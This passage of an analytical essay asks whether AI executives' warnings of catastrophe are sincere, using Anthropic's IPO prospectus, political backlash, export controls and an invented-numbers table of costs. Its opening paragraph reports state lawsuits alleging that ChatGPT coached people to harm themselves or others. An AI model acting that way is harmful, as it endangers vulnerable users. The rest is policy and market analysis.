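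Other plaintiffs have asked for similar restrictions because of harm to users. Claims Journal reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June, saying that ChatGPT had harmed children. In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight more states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached people to hurt themselves or others. They want a court to forbid self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models share human values.

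### The backlash Anthropic told investors to expect

Anthropic says in its prospectus that its dealings with policymakers and its public positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action." Stanciuc reproduces the passage as Maria Curi of Axios quoted it in October. The risks it lists are investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visa decisions. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*, thinks the company is right to worry.

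The filing doesn't name Trump, who had called Amodei a "perfect little angel" in a hostile post the month before. Anthropic says it expects to keep speaking out on AI policy, and Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes Axios' conclusion that the company has no plans to change its behavior.

Anthropic's "public positions" include its support for state laws and its limits on military use, so warnings of catastrophe explain only part of the hostility. But some attacks came soon after such warnings. David Sacks accused the company of fear-mongering the day after Jack Clark's essay on appropriate fear, and Trump called the risks of AI a hoax two days after Amodei's call for a slowdown.

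The passage shows that by October 2026 Anthropic expected a backlash, but it doesn't show whether the company expected one when its leaders signed the extinction statement in 2023. The draft prospectus of June 1 could help narrow down when that expectation began. The Securities and Exchange Commission requires companies to publish their confidential drafts before they start pitching the shares. If the draft already contained the passage, Anthropic expected a backlash before the Commerce Department acted.

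### Costs that a speaker saw coming

People can weigh only the consequences they expect, and Altman could hardly have guessed in 2015 that a joke he told at a conference would appear in a lawsuit eleven years later. He would have told it whether or not he was sincere, so the lawsuit isn't evidence either way.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a warning brings a developer $200 million in extra business, but a political backlash would cost it $2 billion. A sincere chief executive also values having warned people at $600 million, while an insincere one values it at nothing. Each warns only if the expected result is a gain.

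| Chance of a backlash, as the executive sees it | Expected cost | Insincere executive | Sincere executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100 million | Warns (expects to gain $100 million) | Warns (expects to gain $700 million) |
| 25% | $500 million | Keeps quiet (would expect to lose $300 million) | Warns (expects to gain $300 million) |
| 60% | $1.2 billion | Keeps quiet (would expect to lose $1 billion) | Keeps quiet (would expect to lose $400 million) |

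A backlash would cost $2 billion in every row of the table. But an observer can infer sincerity from the warning only if the executive thought the chance of a backlash was around 25 percent. At 5 percent, both the sincere executive and the lying one would have warned, and a backlash would just have been bad luck for the liar.

In 2023, senators from both parties wanted to regulate AI, and a backlash from Washington may well have looked unlikely. By September 2026, Amodei could no longer have thought so. Whatever their reasons, Sacks had attacked his company, the Pentagon had blacklisted it, and the Commerce Department had made it withdraw its models. He called for a slowdown anyway. In October the company told investors that such statements could hurt it, and in November he published another essay on the same theme. Of all the consequences described here, the ones he risked that autumn are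 the best evidence that he is sincere.

These consequences don't settle whether the warnings work as marketing, partly because silence would have carried risks too. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, describes Anthropic's support for safety and regulation as part of its brand, and The State of AI says the company's talk of existential risk has set it apart from competitors. If Amodei had gone quiet under pressure from the White House, he might have lost customers and employees who chose Anthropic for its stance on safety. And since Anthropic was already a target, one more essay may not have added much risk.

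Amodei's job is also fairly safe from unhappy investors. According to Anthropic's prospectus, its seven co-founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust run by people with no financial stake chooses most of the directors. Shareholders who think his warnings are hurting the stock can't vote him out. But he owns shares himself, so he loses money if they are right.

### Whether the costs were large enough to matter

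A critic can accept that Amodei foresaw the harm to Anthropic and reply that it was trivial. Primack (2026), in *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar*, reported two days after the September essay that the company was still likely to go public that year. It did, in a sale worth $81 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes a trillion-dollar company losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it. Losing them may hurt the company, but it evidently didn't stop people from buying the shares.

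However, the costs should be compared only with the part of the $81 billion that the warnings added, because investors would have paid most of the money anyway for a business that had grown twelvefold in a year. If the warnings added 1 percent, they brought in about $810 million, not much more than the rough estimate of $600 million for the June withdrawal. If they added 10 percent, they brought in about $8 billion, and the critic is probably right. Nobody knows the true percentage, and if it is zero, even a small cost exceeded the gain.

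Critics can also argue that official alarm is good publicity. Governments put export controls on missile parts and advanced chips, so a customer might conclude that Fable 5 is extraordinary if the US government won't let foreigners use it.

Anthropic's sales give little support to the idea that the export controls attracted buyers. Its revenue rose 47 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, after roughly doubling in each of the previous three quarters. Growth usually slows as a company gets bigger, and Anthropic was short of computing power, so the slowdown doesn't show that the controls put buyers off. But if they attracted buyers, the effect was too small to stand out. Foreign customers had also learned that Washington could cut them off without notice, which is a good reason to keep a second supplier. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic lists the return of export controls among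 the risks to its business.

Officials' alarm about AI can help a developer's sales only while the developer can still sell its models. If the nonprofits win, a judge will have agreed that frontier AI is powerful enough to be a public danger, but the developers will be unable to release new models.
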